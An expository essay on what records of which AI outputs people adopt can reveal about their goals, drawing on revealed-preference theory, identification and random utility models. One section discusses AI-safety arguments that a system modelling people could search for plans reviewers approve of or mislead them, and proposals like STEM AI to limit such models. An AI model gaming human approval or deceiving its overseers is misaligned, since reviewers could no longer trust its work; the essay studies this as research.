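# Identifying human goals from records of which AI outputs people chose

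## What an adoption record contains and what it means to identify a goal

An adoption record is a log of which outputs of an AI system people chose to use. Companies that run coding assistants keep such logs, and a chatbot's operator can keep one by recording which answers users copy. People choose for reasons, so the log is evidence about what they want. How much we can learn from this evidence is a harder question, and it predates AI. Economists have inferred preferences from purchases since the 1930s, an approach called revealed preference. Econometricians study which facts about a population a given kind of data can determine, and researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, try to infer the goals behind observed behaviour.

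A solver is an AI system that produces outputs (proofs, programs, designs) within a limited domain, which people can adopt or decline. Suppose a programmer named Ana asks a solver for a routine that sorts customer orders, and the solver offers three versions. Fast runs in the least time, Clear is the easiest to read, and Short has the fewest lines. Ana adopts Clear, and the solver logs her choice. Her goal is what she ultimately wants, not which version she prefers that afternoon. She may want a program her colleagues can maintain after she leaves, a quiet code review, or to get home by six, and any of these goals could lead her to choose Clear.

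### Kinds of record

The richest logs record both the choice and the whole menu, meaning every option the person had on that occasion, including adopting nothing. Ana's entry would list Fast, Clear and Short and mark Clear as adopted. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected a real record of this type. Its extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code shows a programmer two completions from different language models, one above the other. The programmer presses Tab to take the upper one or Shift+Tab to take the lower one, or keeps typing and takes neither. Over three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes, roughly one for every 390 suggestions the extension served. Besides the vote, the log holds each model's delay, the file type, the lengths of the completions and of the surrounding code, which model was on top, and a user ID. It holds the code itself only where the user's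 privacy settings allow. Even with a full record, an analyst may therefore have only model names and lengths for the two completions, without the text the programmer read.

Most coding assistants show one suggestion at a time and log whether the developer accepted it. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses 66,329 such entries from a large technology company, where suggestions appear as grey text that developers can accept with a single keystroke. The developer can only choose between the suggestion and nothing. If the solver shows Ana only Clear and she accepts it, her entry contains no comparison with Fast. The company's log also records the preceding code, how long the suggestion took to appear, how much of it the developer accepted, and any edits she made before the next suggestion. Even so, Jiang and colleagues consider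 acceptances and rejections alone insufficient to explain what developers decide.

At the poor end, a log holds only what people adopted. Ana's entry is then Clear, with no trace of Fast or Short, and on days when she adopts nothing there is no entry at all. A chatbot log that marks copied answers is nearly as poor. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, model a copy as the product of two yes-or-no variables,

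Y = Y\* × T,

where Y\* is 1 if the user likes the answer and T is 1 if she is inclined to act on her opinion. Of the four combinations only one, liking and acting, produces a copy. The other three all give Y = 0, so a reader who liked the answer and closed the window leaves the same trace as one who hated it. The log has positives but no definite negatives. (Wang and colleagues simulated the copying on top of existing ratings, so theirs is a model of such logs and doesn't measure how often each case occurs.)

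### From goal to log entry

Several steps lie between what Ana wants and what the log records. She has a goal, forms beliefs about what each version will do, pays attention to some of the versions, judges which would serve her best, and acts. Software then stores some information about what she did. Any of these steps can lead people with different goals to produce the same log entry.

Ana may want speed and adopt Clear because she wrongly believes it is the fastest. Her entry then matches that of a colleague who wants readable code. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) presents an algorithm that infers a person's preferences, beliefs and biases jointly from sequences of actions in a simple grid world. The algorithm infers all three together because an analyst who treats mistakes caused by false beliefs and biases as random error may draw the wrong conclusion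 about preferences.

A person's consideration set is the part of the menu she actually looked at, and it can be much smaller than the menu. Copilot Arena showed two completions in random order, so users who chose on quality alone would have taken the upper one about half the time. They took it 86% of the time. Chi and colleagues checked whether users were just pressing the easier key. The median user spent six seconds before taking the upper completion and nine before taking the lower, which Chi and colleagues took as a sign that the first action was not automatic. It is still unclear whether users read the lower completion and passed it over or barely glanced at it.

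A person who looks at everything can still judge badly. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of radiologists, whose errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the beginning. An algorithm trained on their readings also learns from those they made when tired. As far as Kleinberg and colleagues know, the data for such algorithms typically don't include how many hours the radiologist had worked.

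People can also act against their own judgement. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a smart pantry that restocks whatever its owner eats. The owner cannot resist Doritos when they are in front of him, so he has decided to keep only a few small bags in the house. The pantry records that he eats them and replaces the small bags with large ones, and he ends up eating far more than he wants to. They call tasks like the pantry's inversion problems, because they require inferring a mental state from behaviour. They compare this to sonar, where a submarine commander needs a physical model of how sound travels through water to interpret echo times, and they argue that interpreting behaviour likewise requires a psychological model. More behavioural data improve predictions of behaviour but do not, by themselves, help infer the mental state behind it.

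Whether people accept a suggestion also depends partly on its timing. Several developers at the company that Jiang and colleagues studied reject suggestions when they arrive too often, because the interruptions break their concentration. Copilot Arena's users were also less likely to accept either completion the longer the pair took to appear.

The last step, turning the act into a log entry, can lose detail. *Grounded Copilot* (2022), a study of programmers using GitHub's coding assistant, found that participants picked pieces out of suggestions and sometimes combined pieces from several. One participant, who had forgotten how to declare a hashmap in Java, copied just that line from a longer suggestion. A log with a single yes-or-no field can't represent this well. Fields for the share accepted and for later edits, like those in the company log, recover some of that detail.

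### What unlimited data would leave open

Suppose that Ana adopts Clear on 600 of 1,000 occasions. Her true rate could be 57% or 63%, and narrowing that range with more entries is a problem of estimation. Identification is the problem of determining which goals would be compatible with her rate if we knew it was exactly 60%. In *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of identification in econometrics, Lewbel (2018) puts identification logically before estimation, because no estimator can converge on a quantity that unlimited data would not determine.

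Supply and demand is the textbook example of an identification problem. In 1915 the economist Philip Wright pointed out that an apparent demand curve for pig iron, which sloped upward as if buyers wanted more iron at higher prices, was a supply curve traced out by shifts in demand. More price and quantity data of the same kind would only have made the estimate of that supply curve more precise.

A different kind of data helps. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (Jung, Seo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark built around this point. The benchmark simulates one world, fixes the effect that a method has to recover, and varies only which variables are available. One version of the data includes the otherwise hidden common cause of treatment and outcome, another includes a randomised nudge towards treatment, and two more include other helpful variables. Given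 its assumptions, each version determines the effect uniquely. Without any of these variables, comparing treated and untreated cases mixes the effect with the influence of the common cause, and adding more cases doesn't separate them. Kinds of adoption record also differ in which variables they include, even when the world behind them is the same.

In Lewbel's exact definitions, θ is the unknown quantity, such as Ana's ranking of the three versions, and φ is everything that unlimited data of the given kind would reveal.

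- Two values of θ are *observationally equivalent* if some φ is compatible with both.
- θ is *point identified* if no two different values of it are observationally equivalent.
- θ is *partially identified* if the data rule out some values and leave more than one. The remaining values form the identified set.

Suppose Ana reads every version, never errs, is never indifferent between versions, and always adopts one. Three versions can be ranked in six ways. If the solver offers her each pair in turn, and she takes Clear over Fast, Clear over Short and Fast over Short, only one ranking fits, so the record point-identifies it. If the solver always offers all three together and she always takes Clear, two rankings fit, one with Fast second and one with Short second. The record then only partially identifies her ranking, and ten thousand more entries of the same kind would not rule out either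 one.

Observational equivalence is easiest to see at the level of goals. Ana might want code that her colleagues can maintain, or she might want to get through code review. As long as her reviewers reward readable code, she would adopt the same version from every menu under either goal. The record can therefore determine her ranking completely without identifying her goal.

A person's choices can fail to narrow down her preferences at all. *The Empirical Implications of Privacy-Aware Choice* (2014) models a person who knows that an observer is inferring her preferences from her choices, and who cares what the observer concludes. Any behaviour is then consistent with any preferences over the objects themselves. For example, Ana might take Clear to keep the solver's operator from learning that she likes Short. An impossibility theorem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences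 of irrational agents* (2017) supports a similar conclusion for people whose degree of rationality is unknown.

All these results depend on assumptions. Lewbel notes that identification always requires a model, even in a pure experiment, and the result in Ana's case relied heavily on the assumption that she reads everything and never errs. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, describes a more cautious procedure, in which the analyst first works out the identified set from the data alone, then adds assumptions step by step and reports how much each one shrinks the set. Molinari also repeats Koopmans and Reiersøl's 1950 warning against choosing a model because it makes the interesting quantity identifiable. The warning is relevant to goals because the convenient assumption, that people choose what is best for them, is one nobody fully believes.

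Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, apply the analysis to goals. They represent a goal by a reward function R, which assigns a score to each step a person or machine takes, and they treat a data source as a function f from reward functions to data. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of data from that source can distinguish R₁ from R₂. The reward functions therefore fall into groups that produce identical data, and a learner can at best find the right group. Anything computed from the data is at least as ambiguous, so reducing a full log to the adopted outputs can lose information about goals but cannot add any.

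The same framework also shows when ambiguity is harmless. Let g(R) be what one wants to compute from the goal R, such as a forecast or a plan. If g gives the same answer for every reward function in a group, it doesn't matter which of them is the true one. A solver that only has to predict which version Ana will take next doesn't need to know whether she cares about maintenance or about review. But if her reviewers start to prefer brevity, the two goals lead to different choices, and the solver needs to know which one she has.

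### Who hopes for which answer

One group of researchers wants AI systems to learn what people want. As Skalse and colleagues explain, it is often very hard to write a reward function by hand that reliably produces the right behaviour in complex tasks, so these researchers try to learn one from people instead. Adoption logs are attractive for this purpose because copies and clicks are recorded without extra effort from the user, whereas ratings and comparisons, as Wang and colleagues point out, interrupt the user. A large identified set is a hazard for this group because a system could settle on a wrong goal that fits every entry in the log, then act on it in a situation where the real goal calls for different behaviour.

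Others want highly capable solvers that hold as little information about people as possible. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant made an early case for this in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). One of their arguments is that a system's work is harder to check if the system models people. Suppose an AI system designs a transit network for a city, and the plans look good to human reviewers. If the system had no model of people, the reviewers' approval is good evidence about the network. If it had such a model and searched for plans that people would approve of, their approval is weaker evidence because it is partly a product of the search. A related worry is deception, since a system without a detailed model of people would have much less information to use if it came to mislead them.

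A proposal known as STEM AI is an extreme version of this approach. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which expose a model's internal workings, to check that it considers nothing else. This would considerably limit the model's uses. Protein folding needs no knowledge of people, but running a company does, and so does much of the work of making other AI systems safe. The restriction could also fail, because a model confined to abstract problems might still build a second model that isn't. The checking argument is weaker where a test doesn't rely on human opinion, as with a proof that a computer can verify, and strongest for designs that only human judgement can assess.

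Adoption logs complicate the plan, because a solver trained only on sorting routines starts to learn about Ana once its developers also train it on which routines she kept. Developers who want to keep the solver from learning what people want would therefore welcome a failure of identification. If even an endless log is compatible with most of the goals a person might have, they could use adoptions to improve the solver without teaching it those goals. How much protection that gives depends on what the solver could do despite the ambiguity. A solver that cannot tell whether Ana cares about maintenance or review may still learn that she adopts whatever looks readable, and a bad routine could then get into her file just because it looks readable.

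## What the choices of a perfectly consistent person determine

Suppose Ana reads every version the solver offers, knows what each one will do, and always picks one she likes at least as much as any other. Her choices are about as informative as an analyst could hope for, so if the analyst can't determine something about her goals from her record, they can't determine it from a less careful person's record either. Economists have studied this ideal case since 1938, when Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of consumer behaviour on choices.

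The economists of the 1870s explained purchases by feelings of pleasure and pain. Their successors in the 1930s kept only a ranking of options in the consumer's mind. Samuelson originally wanted to leave out mental states altogether. He started from the idea that a shopper who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another reveals that she prefers the first. *The Road to Rationalization*, Hands's history of consumer theory, describes both changes as attempts to base the theory more firmly on observation.

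### Testing a list of purchases

Suppose Ana buys only apples and bread. In week 1 apples cost $1 each and loaves $2, and she buys four apples and one loaf for $6. In week 2 apples cost $2 each and loaves $1, and she buys one apple and four loaves, again for $6. In each week the other week's basket would have cost $9, more than she spent, so we can't tell from these purchases which basket she prefers.

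Suppose she instead buys the bread-heavy basket in week 1, when bread is expensive, and the apple-heavy basket in week 2, when apples are. Each week she spends $9 on one basket when she could have bought the other for $6 and spent the remaining $3 on extra food. If she always values a little more food, her first choice implies that she prefers the bread-heavy basket, and her second implies that she prefers the apple-heavy one. No utility function that rises with the amount of food fits both choices.

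To state the test in general, let pₜ be the list of prices on occasion t, xₜ the quantities Ana buys, and pₜ · y the cost of a basket y at those prices.

- xₜ R y means that y cost no more than xₜ when she bought xₜ: pₜ · y ≤ pₜ · xₜ.
- xₜ P y means that y cost strictly less: pₜ · y < pₜ · xₜ.

Purchases satisfy the *weak axiom of revealed preference* (WARP) if there are no two occasions with xₜ R xₛ and xₛ P xₜ. They satisfy the *generalized axiom* (GARP) if no chain x₁ R x₂ R … R xₖ, of any length, closes with xₖ P x₁. Fostel, Scarf and Todd (2003) note in *Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem* that Samuelson thought the weak axiom was enough to recover a utility function. WARP and GARP are equivalent when there are only two goods. With more goods, a shopper can satisfy WARP and still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Hendrik Houthakker later supplied the condition that rules this out.

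In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that GARP is all that utility maximisation implies for a finite list of purchases. By his theorem, the purchases satisfy GARP exactly when one can find a number uₜ and a positive number λₜ for each occasion such that

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ · (xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of occasions s and t.

Here uₜ is the utility of the basket xₜ, and λₜ converts dollars on occasion t into utility. The inequality limits how much better xₛ can be than xₜ, given what it would have cost to buy xₛ instead. Once such numbers exist, they yield a utility function:

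U(x) = the smallest, over all t, of uₜ + λₜ pₜ · (x − xₜ).

*Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) gives a short proof that this function fits the data. Any basket that Ana could have afforded when she bought xₜ cost no more than xₜ, so the term for occasion t gives it at most uₜ. U is the smallest of the terms, so the basket's utility is also at most uₜ. The utility of xₜ is exactly uₜ, so Ana could not have afforded a basket with higher utility.

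A computer can run the test quickly. It records every direct comparison R, adds the comparisons that chains imply, and looks for two baskets where a chain leads from the first to the second but the second is strictly preferred to the first. The number of steps grows with the cube of the number of purchases.

The resulting utility function is easy to over-interpret, because functions that rank the baskets differently may fit the same choices. For Ana's original two weeks, with both λ's set to 1, the inequalities reduce to u₂ ≤ u₁ + 3 and u₁ ≤ u₂ + 3. The values u₁ = 0 and u₂ = 2 satisfy them, and so do u₁ = 2 and u₂ = 0, so one resulting function favours the bread-heavy basket and the other favours the apple-heavy one. Fostel and colleagues warn that whenever each chosen basket was too expensive on all the other occasions, the analyst can rank the baskets in any order. *Revealed Price Preference*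 (2018) states the general rule that, unless a chain of purchases leads from basket A to basket B, some preference that fits the data ranks B above A.

The theorem also gives the function a convenient shape (continuous and concave, so extra food adds less and less utility), but no finite list of purchases could have contradicted that shape. Philip Reny proved in 2015 that GARP still guarantees an increasing utility function for infinite lists, but he also constructed infinite lists that satisfy GARP and that no increasing concave function fits.

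### Menus without prices

Ana pays nothing extra for Clear, and nobody can say that one program contains more of everything than another. We therefore need a version of the theory without prices to analyze adoption records, and Marcel Richter published one in 1966. In his version, x R y means that she chose x from a menu containing y, and x P y means that she chose x and would not have accepted y. Under Richter's *congruence axiom*, there is again no chain of R's that closes with a P. He proved that choices satisfy this axiom exactly when the options she accepts on every menu are the best ones there according to a single ranking. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that this result holds for options of any kind, so it applies to programs and proofs as well as groceries.

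The table shows which of Ana's six possible rankings survive as she makes two choices, assuming again that she is never indifferent.

| Ranking, best first | After Clear over Fast | After Clear over Short as well |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, Fast, Short | fits | fits |
| Clear, Short, Fast | fits | fits |
| Short, Clear, Fast | fits | ruled out |
| Fast, Clear, Short | ruled out | ruled out |
| Fast, Short, Clear | ruled out | ruled out |
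| Short, Fast, Clear | ruled out | ruled out |

A different second menu could have revealed Ana's full ranking. If the solver had offered Fast and Short after the first choice, and she had taken Fast, only the ranking Clear, Fast, Short would have remained. Two well-chosen menus can therefore reveal more than ten thousand repetitions of a poorly chosen one. There are 24 possible rankings of four versions and 720 of six, so the choice of menus matters more as the number of versions grows. Menus of two are enough to identify Ana's ranking. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) has a related result for a model of less orderly choosers, in which an analyst can use their choices from menus of two and three options to predict their choices from every larger menu.

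Some pairs of choices fit no ranking. If Ana takes Clear when the solver offers Fast and Clear, but takes Fast when it offers Fast, Clear and Short, her ranking would have to put Clear both above and below Fast. Three choices can also contradict each other even when any two of them are compatible. For example, Clear over Fast, Fast over Short and Short over Clear form a loop.

Suppose the solver shows its versions one at a time, and Ana accepts Clear and rejects Fast and Short. She then prefers Clear to having no version, and having no version to either Fast or Short. We can therefore infer from her record that she ranks Clear above Fast, even though they never appeared together. If she accepts all three, however, all six rankings of them remain possible no matter how long the log grows.

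Such records can also be hard to test for consistency, because a contradiction can arise only if the same outputs appear on more than one menu. A solver that writes new code for each request may never offer the same output twice, in which case the record passes the test however erratically the person chooses. An analyst can get around this by treating similar outputs as one option, for instance by grouping all the readable versions. But the grouping assumes that Ana doesn't care about the differences within a group, which is part of what the analyst wanted to find out.

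### What remains open when every menu is observed

Suppose the solver has offered every possible menu and Ana's ranking turns out to be Clear, Fast, Short. Her choices fit scores of 3, 2 and 1; 100, 2 and 1; or 3, 2.9 and −50. If a utility function u fits, so does f(u) for any strictly increasing f, because f preserves the order. Economists call a utility function *ordinal* when only its order carries information. We therefore can't tell from Ana's record whether she would be dismayed to lose Clear or would hardly notice.

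Richer menus can reveal trade-offs. The solver might offer her a choice between Fast immediately and Clear after an hour's wait. By varying the wait, an analyst could learn the longest delay she would accept for Clear, which gives its value over Fast in hours of waiting. Her choices still give only a ranking, now of versions combined with delays, and don't show how much an hour matters to her.

If Ana can be indifferent between outputs, her choices determine much less about her goals. Any choice is a best option for someone who is indifferent between all outputs, so total indifference fits every possible record. Analyses of purchase data avoid this problem by assuming that more is better. Richter's axiom avoids it by using the full set of options the person would have accepted, but a log usually records only the one she chose.

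Another solution is to assume that some changes are improvements. Dziewulski and colleagues describe a version of GARP that works with any such agreed order. Suppose the agreed order ranks the faster of two otherwise identical programs higher, and let Slow be Fast with a pointless delay added. If Ana chooses Clear over Fast, she must also prefer Clear to Slow, which the solver never offered her. If she chooses Slow when Fast is available, no ranking that respects the agreed order fits her choice. The order also rules out total indifference, which would rank Fast and Slow equally. These conclusions depend on the agreed order, and for most differences between programs, such as readability against length, there is no such agreement.

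### What choices between gambles add

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to recover more than the order of a person's preferences from their choices. Suppose we assign Clear a utility of 1 and Short a utility of 0, and offer Ana a choice between Fast for certain and a gamble that yields Clear with probability q and Short otherwise. If she maximises expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities, she values the gamble at q. If she takes the gamble when q is 0.8 but takes Fast when q is 0.7, the utility of Fast must lie between 0.7 and 0.8, and further gambles can narrow it to, say, 0.75.

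Scores of 3, 2 and 1 no longer fit, because they put Fast halfway between the other two. We can still change only the zero point and the unit, by replacing u with a·u + b, where a > 0. Economists call such a utility function *cardinal*. On any of these scales, the step from Short up to Fast is three times as large as the step from Fast up to Clear.

This ratio measures willingness to gamble, which is different from strength of preference. Someone who dislikes risk will give up a safe middle option only for good odds, even if she feels that the two steps are equal. The method also assumes expected utility, which is a stronger assumption than consistency, and it requires gambles with known odds. An adoption record has few of those. When Ana adopts code that she hasn't tested, she is taking a gamble whose odds exist only in her beliefs.

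Even a unique scale can be hard to estimate from finite data. *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) shows that an analyst's estimates can fit larger and larger data sets perfectly and still converge to the wrong utility. In Ana's case, the estimate after k choices might be 1 + 1/k for Clear, 1 + 0.75/k for Fast, and 1 for Short. Each estimate predicts all her choices correctly, including those between gambles. But as k grows, all three scores approach 1, and in the limit they describe someone who doesn't care which version she gets. Holding the top and bottom scores fixed prevents the problem in this small example.

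Chambers and colleagues consider a broader class of cases, bets that pay money depending on how uncertain events turn out. They assume that a person prefers one bet to another if it pays more in every event. Under that assumption, an experiment rich enough to recover her preferences also recovers her utility function and, under subjective expected utility, her beliefs about the events. Enough choices between pairs of bets can recover the preferences themselves. These results again depend on the analyst knowing in advance what makes an option better, which is possible with money but mostly not with code.

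### How consistent real people are

Few people pass the GARP test perfectly, so economists measure how far they miss. The usual score, from 0 to 1, is the fraction of a person's budgets that is left after shrinking them just enough to remove her contradictions. Ana spent $9 each week when the other basket cost $6, so her budgets would have to shrink by a third, which gives her a score of 0.67.

In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) tested 1,182 Dutch adults, recruited at random from a panel designed to represent the country's Dutch-speaking households. Each participant made 25 choices online, dividing points between two accounts at varying rates of exchange, knowing that a fair coin toss would decide which account counted. The experimenters then paid out one of the 25 rounds at €0.25 a point. The average score was 0.881. Younger, richer and better educated people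 scored higher, and a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19 percent more household wealth, after controlling for income and education. Choi and colleagues take this as evidence that the test measures an ability people also use outside the laboratory.

A later test casts doubt on how general the ability is. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave a similar task with 22 rounds to 1,055 regular customers of a Chinese supermarket chain and also analyzed two years of their meat and vegetable purchases. The average score was 0.941 in the experiment, where 28.2% of participants had no contradictions, and 0.946 in the supermarket, where 15.5% had none. Yet a person's score in one setting gave practically no indication of their score in the other.

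Most shoppers' high scores in the supermarket data could also have come from steady habits, without any adjustment to prices. The test can detect chaotic behaviour, since simulated shoppers who chose at random rarely scored above 0.9. In a harder comparison, Chen and colleagues shuffled each person's own spending shares among the months or rounds. About 77% of participants in the experiment were clearly more consistent than their shuffled data, but only 23% of the shoppers were.

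Another measure is how much a trader could earn from a person's contradictions. In Ana's swapped weeks, a trader could buy each basket for $6 in the week when it was cheap and sell it to her for $9 in the other, making $6 on her total spending of $18. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026) applies this measure to the grocery purchases of 494 households over 26 weeks. Of these, 396 violated GARP, but their money pump index averaged only 0.0587, or about 6% of spending. Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests*, similarly found that 38 consumers were very close to perfect optimisation.

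All these people were choosing under budgets, so the analyst could see from the prices which baskets they could afford and which cost less. Their scores are weak evidence about programmers choosing code, especially since the scores don't even carry over from an experiment to a supermarket.

### When the same option means different things

People sometimes have good reasons for choices that seem to contradict each other. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen described a dinner guest who would like the last apple in a fruit basket but takes nothing, because taking the last one would be rude. If there were two apples, he would take one. His recorded choices would therefore seem to show that he prefers nothing to an apple and also an apple to nothing. In another of Sen's examples, a person accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but declines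 when the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, because she has learned something about him from the added option.

Ana could behave the same way. She might ordinarily choose Fast over Clear, but choose Clear when the menu also includes a version that deletes the orders it should sort, because the broken version gives her a reason to distrust the solver and Clear is the one she can check. An analyst could exclude this case by assuming that Ana already knows what every version does, but that assumption wouldn't exclude the case of the dinner guest, who already knows everything about the apples.

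The natural fix is to describe the options more fully, so that "the last apple" and "one of two apples" count as different things. This restores consistency, but if every option's description includes the menu it came from, no option appears on two menus and any behaviour passes the test. The analyst therefore has to decide which differences between menus matter to the person. Sen concluded that choices can't be tested for consistency by looking at the choices alone, because whether two choices conflict depends on the aims and norms behind them.

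Choi and colleagues allow for something similar in their experiment. A person's utility may depend on a factor the analyst doesn't see, such as a reference point. Her choices will still satisfy GARP if that factor stays fixed, but they may not if it varies, even though she does what she wants every time.

### Whether choices define what a person prefers

A person can also be perfectly consistent and still choose badly. In the Dutch experiment, a participant who put every point into the same account each time would have scored a perfect 1 for consistency, even though the two accounts were equally likely to pay out and the chosen one was often more expensive. People can also be consistent by following a simple rule when a problem is too complicated to think through. Choi and colleagues note that the ranking revealed by such choices may not be the person's true one.

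Iason Gabriel raises a broader objection in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). People sometimes prefer things that harm them, and people who have had to live with little may adapt their preferences to what they can get. An AI system that served their revealed preferences could serve them badly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that preferences leave out much of the content of human values, and that some values may be impossible to weigh on a single scale. Ana might find that neither Clear nor Fast is better and that they aren't equally good either. She still has to submit something, and the log will record her pick the same way it would record a firm preference.

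Defenders of revealed preference can reply that these objections read too much into the word "preference". Chambers and colleagues write that "preferences essentially are choices", because a preference for x over y means that the person would choose x if offered the two. On this definition, a preference implies nothing about anyone's feelings or welfare, so it cannot be mistaken about them. Hands (2014), in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*, cautions that revealed preference is a broad programme with sharply different versions, and not everyone who uses its tests accepts this definition. Choi and colleagues, for example, distinguish the revealed ranking from the true one, so they evidently treat choices as evidence of something beyond the choices themselves.

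Defining preferences as choices is reasonable for forecasting demand, and it rules out any difference between a person's preferences and her choices. It does not show that her choices are good for her, which was Gabriel's point. It also has an odd consequence for Ana, whose goal could be either maintainable code or code that gets through review. Under this definition, the two goals differ only in what she would choose in circumstances that haven't yet arisen.

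## What acceptance rates determine when choices are noisy or people differ

A programmer who sees the same two versions a hundred times won't choose the same one every time. Consistency tests count each change as a contradiction, but random utility models, which go back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in the 1920s, treat it as noise. In these models, an option's utility on a given occasion is a fixed part plus a random part, and the person chooses the option with the higher total. The random part can represent misperception, passing moods or, in a pooled record, differences between people. The identification problem is to determine which fixed parts are compatible with the exact choice rates.

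### From a choice rate to a utility difference

The usual assumption about the noise is noisy rationality: the probability that Ana chooses a version is proportional to the exponential of its utility. Let β be her precision, which is higher the more reliably she takes the better version. When the solver offers her Clear and Fast,

P(Clear) = exp(β·u(Clear)) / [exp(β·u(Clear)) + exp(β·u(Fast))].

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(β·u(Clear)), and writing Δ for u(Clear) − u(Fast), gives the *logit rule*:

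P(Clear) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)).

The odds of Clear, P/(1 − P), are then exp(βΔ), so an analyst can recover βΔ from the rate by taking the logarithm of the odds:

ln[P/(1 − P)] = βΔ.

If Ana takes Clear 80% of the time, the odds are 4 and the log-odds are 1.39. At 60% the odds are 1.5 and the log-odds are 0.41, and at 50% the log-odds are zero.

Under this rule, an analyst can learn more from noisy choices than from perfectly consistent ones. Suppose Ana takes Clear over Short 80% of the time and Clear over Fast 60% of the time. The log-odds of these choices are 1.39 and 0.41, so Fast ranks above Short by 1.39 − 0.41 = 0.98. The rule therefore predicts that she will take Fast over Short 73% of the time, which the analyst can check. It also places Fast about 71% of the way from Short to Clear in value. If Ana were perfectly consistent, the analyst would need gambles with known odds to learn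 this spacing. As β grows, the rates approach 0% or 100%, and the analyst can recover only the ranking.

Acceptance rates alone can't separate the precision β from the utility difference Δ. A utility difference of 1.39 with a precision of 1 produces the same acceptance rate as a difference of 0.139 with a precision of 10. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that even unlimited choice data can't separate the two. If Ana takes Clear 80% of the time and her colleague Ben takes it 60% of the time, she may care more about the difference, or she may be choosing more carefully. A drop in Ana's own rate to 60% on Friday afternoons could likewise mean that she cares less about the difference then or is choosing less carefully.

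### Why the shape of the noise matters

Suppose that on 60% of occasions Clear is worth 1 more to Ana than Fast. On the other 40%, when customers have been complaining about delays, Fast is worth 3 more than Clear. She always takes the version she values more at that moment, so she takes Clear 60% of the time. But the average value of Clear minus Fast is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, which favours Fast. An analyst who applies the logit rule would infer +0.41, which has the wrong sign.

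Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) explain in *Time Will Tell* that preferences cannot be inferred from noisy choices without assumptions about the distribution of the noise. Any acceptance rate is compatible with either option being better on average, because in each case some noise that averages zero could produce that rate.

An earlier version of the paper, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), has an example in which lopsided noise arises naturally. A person chooses between a certain payment of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of 20, and her appetite for risk varies from one occasion to the next. She takes the certain payment 60% of the time, but the lottery has the higher average utility because she values it far more when her appetite for risk is high. Assumptions about noise have also affected published conclusions. In a 2000 study of risky choice, the data favoured alternatives to expected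 utility if the noise was assumed to be equally large in every choice, but not if it was allowed to vary.

Symmetric noise, a weaker assumption than the logit rule, is enough to get the sign right. If the noise is equally likely to push the difference up or down by any given amount, the option that Ana chooses more than half the time also has the higher average utility. Her lopsided case violates symmetry, but we could not tell that from the rates.

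Alós-Ferrer and colleagues identify preference with the average, though they allow that an analyst might want some other summary. An analyst who counted occasions instead could say that Ana prefers Clear, because she prefers it on most of them. The average matters if a solver has to settle on one version for every occasion, since Ana would then lose more from Clear than from Fast. All these models also assume that errors cancel out over time, but systematic errors, such as a habit of overrating short code, would not.

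### What response times add

Data on how long each choice took can replace some of these assumptions. Psychologists have long found that people decide faster when the options differ more, whether they are judging which of two numbers is larger or which of two colours they like better. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues add this pattern to the random utility model by assuming that people choose faster when the momentary utility difference is larger, in either direction. They don't assume a particular formula for the relationship.

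Their condition for concluding that Ana prefers Clear is that Clear leads at every cut-off time. The analyst counts the choices she made within two seconds, within three seconds, and so on, and Clear must have at least as many as Fast in every count. In symbols, if p is the rate at which she takes Clear, and F_C(t) and F_F(t) are the shares of her Clear and Fast choices that took at most t seconds,

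p · F_C(t) ≥ (1 − p) · F_F(t) for every t.

This works because the choices she made within t seconds are those where the utility difference exceeded some size v. If Clear leads at every cut-off t, then for every v, differences larger than v favour Clear at least as often as they favour Fast, so the average difference can't favour Fast.

In the lopsided example, suppose Ana takes six seconds to choose when the difference is 1 and two seconds when it is 3. Fast then leads in every count from two seconds until just before six, so the condition fails and the analyst avoids the wrong conclusion. But the analyst can't conclude that she prefers Fast either, because Clear leads once the slower choices are included. The analyst can tell from the times that her preferences for Fast are stronger when they occur, but not that they are three times as strong. If they were only 1.1 times as strong, Clear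 would be better on average.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that the condition always holds for the preferred option when the noise is symmetric, as it is under the logit rule. An analyst who believes in that rule would therefore reach the same ranking by using the condition, and would avoid a mistake if the rule is wrong.

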